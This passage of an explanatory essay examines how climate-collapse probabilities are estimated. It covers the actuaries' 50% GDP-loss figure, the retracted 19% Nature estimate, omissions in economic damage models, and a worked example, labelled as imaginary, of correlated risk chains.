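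| Lynas | Collapse of civilisation | 3°C of warming | 30–40% |

Surveys of specialists tend to cover narrower outcomes, such as food-related unrest, which is much less severe than state failure. Jones, Bedenham and colleagues (2026) write in *Planetary Solvency* that experts consider such unrest in Britain "at least possible" within a decade. However, only a minority of the 58 food specialists in the 2023 survey behind this claim, just over 40%, gave that answer.

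### How the actuaries reached 50%

*Planetary Solvency*, a report by the British Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, contains the best-known economic warning. It warns that the world could lose 50% of its GDP between 2070 and 2090.

*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) took this figure from a 2023 report that used a reverse stress test, in which an insurer imagines its own ruin and works backwards to find what could cause it. Following the economist Steve Keen, the actuaries assume that people cannot adapt beyond some level of warming, so nearly all economic activity stops. They then draw an S-shaped curve from today's small losses to the near-total loss at that level. The figure is not a sum of estimated damages, and *Parasol Lost* acknowledges that the method does not model individual risks.

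A simplified version shows how much depends on the first assumption. If warming costs 1% of GDP at today's 1.4°C and 99% at the temperature of ruin, a standard S-curve through those points always reaches 50% halfway between the two temperatures.

| Assumed temperature of ruin | Loss reaches 50% at | Loss at 2°C | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 2.7°C | 8% | 74% |
| 5°C | 3.2°C | 4% | 38% |
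| 6°C | 3.7°C | 3% | 20% |

Nobody has good evidence for choosing one of these rows over another. The 50% figure therefore follows from assuming that civilisation could not survive such heat, and is not evidence for that assumption.

It is also unclear what the 50% measures. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year, halving its size in 2080 would still leave it nearly twice as large as today's. Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the report, rejects that reading. In an interview for *An Economist’s Dire Forecast About Just How Much Climate Change Will Impact* (Doering, 2025), he suggested thinking of the figure as "a fifty-fifty chance of losing everything or having a major social collapse". The average loss is the same whether the economy is certain to halve or has an even chance of vanishing, but the possible outcomes are very different.

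In Resilience's *Yet another apocalyptic prediction…* (2026), climate researcher Ben Shread-Hewitt compares a 50% loss to Ukraine's losses during its war with Russia. Ukraine's economy shrank by less than that, just under 30% in 2022, the worst year. But its government has kept working, so even a very large economic loss need not destroy a state. Shread-Hewitt also objects that the actuaries' definition of planetary insolvency, "significant societal disruption", is too vague to distinguish a hard decade from a collapse.

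Some readers have also wrongly concluded that the actuaries expected 3°C of warming by 2050 to cause more than four billion deaths, because their severity table classes both as "extreme". IFoA has explained that each column of the table is a separate scale. The actuaries made no forecast of deaths, because they found too little research. But their one-page summary, IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* (2025), made this mistake easy to make by listing 2°C of warming and over two billion deaths together as "catastrophic" impacts.

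Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard Beta* gives probabilities for different levels of severity, based on its authors' judgement. It rates a loss of more than 25% of GDP by 2050 as "possible", defined as a 40 to 60% chance. It also gives a 40 to 90% chance of outcomes ranging from some political breakdown in the most vulnerable states to the failure of those states, with mass deaths. This rating for society is two levels below the worst, which includes state failure or political fragmentation worldwide. Even the actuaries' dashboard therefore warns mainly of local collapses by 2050.

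### The retracted 19%

The dashboard's economic rating relies on a forecast that climate change will cut GDP by 19% by 2050, from a paper that its authors have retracted. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK estimated in *Nature* that income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change, and about 62% lower by 2100. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks had just used the estimates to update its climate scenarios when the paper drew criticism.

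Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques. The first concerned errors in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate for 2100 fell to about a third of its original size, in line with earlier studies. In the second, Christof Schötz pointed out that the economies of linked regions tend to grow and shrink together, so the data held less independent information than the method assumed. He calculated that correcting for this made the results statistically insignificant.

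The three researchers broadly accepted the criticisms and retracted the paper in December 2025. Their revised estimate was 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty, but Schötz thought it still ignored many of the links between regions. In a statement from PIK, the researchers maintained that climate change does substantial economic damage, which would cost more than ambitious emissions cuts. Neither estimate supports a 40 to 60% chance of losing more than a quarter of GDP, because the original had a likely range of 11 to 29% and the revised one is too uncertain.

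### What economic models leave out

Trust and colleagues report that estimates of the damage from 3°C of warming by 2100 range from 2 to 44% of GDP. The lowest comes from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who assumed that climate would barely affect 87% of the economy, largely because people do that work indoors. This is a poor assumption, because indoor workers still have to eat and get to work.

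That mistake does not explain all the low estimates. Junya Takakura and colleagues added up harm to farming, health, outdoor work, power stations and flooded property, and still found a loss of only about 2% at 2.7°C and 5 to 10% at 4.4°C. Such models omit war and tipping points, as Halstead acknowledges, and rarely count mass migration. Models that project from past relationships between weather and income have a similar gap, because the past data include no example of 3°C of warming.

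Like the losses Halstead cites, most of these are shortfalls relative to what a growing economy would have produced. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, calculates that a 15% loss by 2050 would reduce annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with average growth of roughly 3% since 1960. It finds continued growth hard to reconcile with climate scientists' warnings.

People who trust the models reply that if warming does little direct damage to food, water and income, it should seldom trigger the wars and migrations that such damage would cause. Their critics answer that the direct damage may look small only because the models leave out how one kind of harm worsens another.

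The first argument is strong for gradual losses but weaker for sudden ones, because a small physical change can do a lot of harm when governments panic, as they did in 2007–08. The models are decent evidence that ordinary warming will not make the world poorer than it is today by 2060, but poor evidence about the chance of war or a trade breakdown.

### A chain with made-up numbers

One way to estimate the chance of collapse is to multiply the chances of each event it would require. The numbers here are imaginary, so the result is not a forecast. Suppose collapse by 2060 requires five events in a row. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the world will be hostile in the coming decades, with great powers at odds and little foreign aid, and an 80% chance it will be cooperative.

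| Event | Average chance | In a hostile world | In a cooperative world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests fail badly for two years | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Export bans stop most grain trade | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Many importing states fail | 25% | 65% | 15% |
| Major exporters fail too | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| The breakdown lasts for decades | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| **All five** | **0.05%** | **4.2%** | **0.0045%** |

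Multiplying the average chances gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000:

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005

This is far too low, because the events share a cause. The hostile world makes all of them more likely at once:

0.20 × 4.2% + 0.80 × 0.0045% ≈ 0.85%

The answer is 17 times higher, although the average chance of each event has not changed. The first event is also evidence about which world people live in. After two failed harvests, the chance that the world is hostile rises from 20% to 60%, so the chance of widespread export bans is 60% rather than 40%.

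Collapse could also come about through several different chains of events. If there were four, each as likely as this one and all affected by the same hostile world, the chance that at least one leads to collapse would be about 3.2%, more than 60 times the first answer. Halving the chance of a hostile world would reduce this to 1.6%, because better relations between governments would make every chain less likely.

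Multiplying the probabilities of many steps in a chain of events can make almost any disaster look impossible, and the result can be too low if the steps share a cause but are treated as independent. Adding the probabilities of many such chains can make a disaster look likely, and it counts the same risk twice if two chains describe the same disaster.

### Should anyone give odds?

Some people think these numbers are meaningless because there is no record of worldwide collapses comparable to insurers' records of claims. The actuaries themselves distinguish risk from uncertainty, where nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. In the imaginary example, reasonable-looking choices changed the answer more than 60-fold. People can also remember a published number long after they have forgotten its author's warnings.

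The usual reply is that governments assume a probability whenever they decide whether to guard against a risk, even if they don't state it. Suppose a grain reserve would cost £1 billion a year and prevent £200 billion of harm in a year of severe shortage. It would be worth buying if the chance of such a shortage in any year were above 0.5%. A government that rejects the reserve as poor value is acting as if the chance were lower. Stating a figure would at least let other people challenge it. Trust and colleagues argue that a best estimate is better than none. A model that omits a danger because nobody can measure it in effect sets its probability at zero.

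This reply is right about the need to choose, but it doesn't make any particular number reliable. Rejecting the reserve implies only that the chance is below 0.5%, which could mean 0.4% or 0.0001%. The government might also have rejected it for other reasons, such as a lack of money. An estimate isn't supported by the fact that nobody can disprove it either, since nobody can disprove Lynas's 30 to 40% or Ord's 1 in 1,000.

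Giving a range, with its assumptions and a separate statement of confidence, answers much of the objection. Readers who reject an assumption can then replace it and see how much the estimate changes. The British security analysts took this approach with their fixed scale of probabilities.
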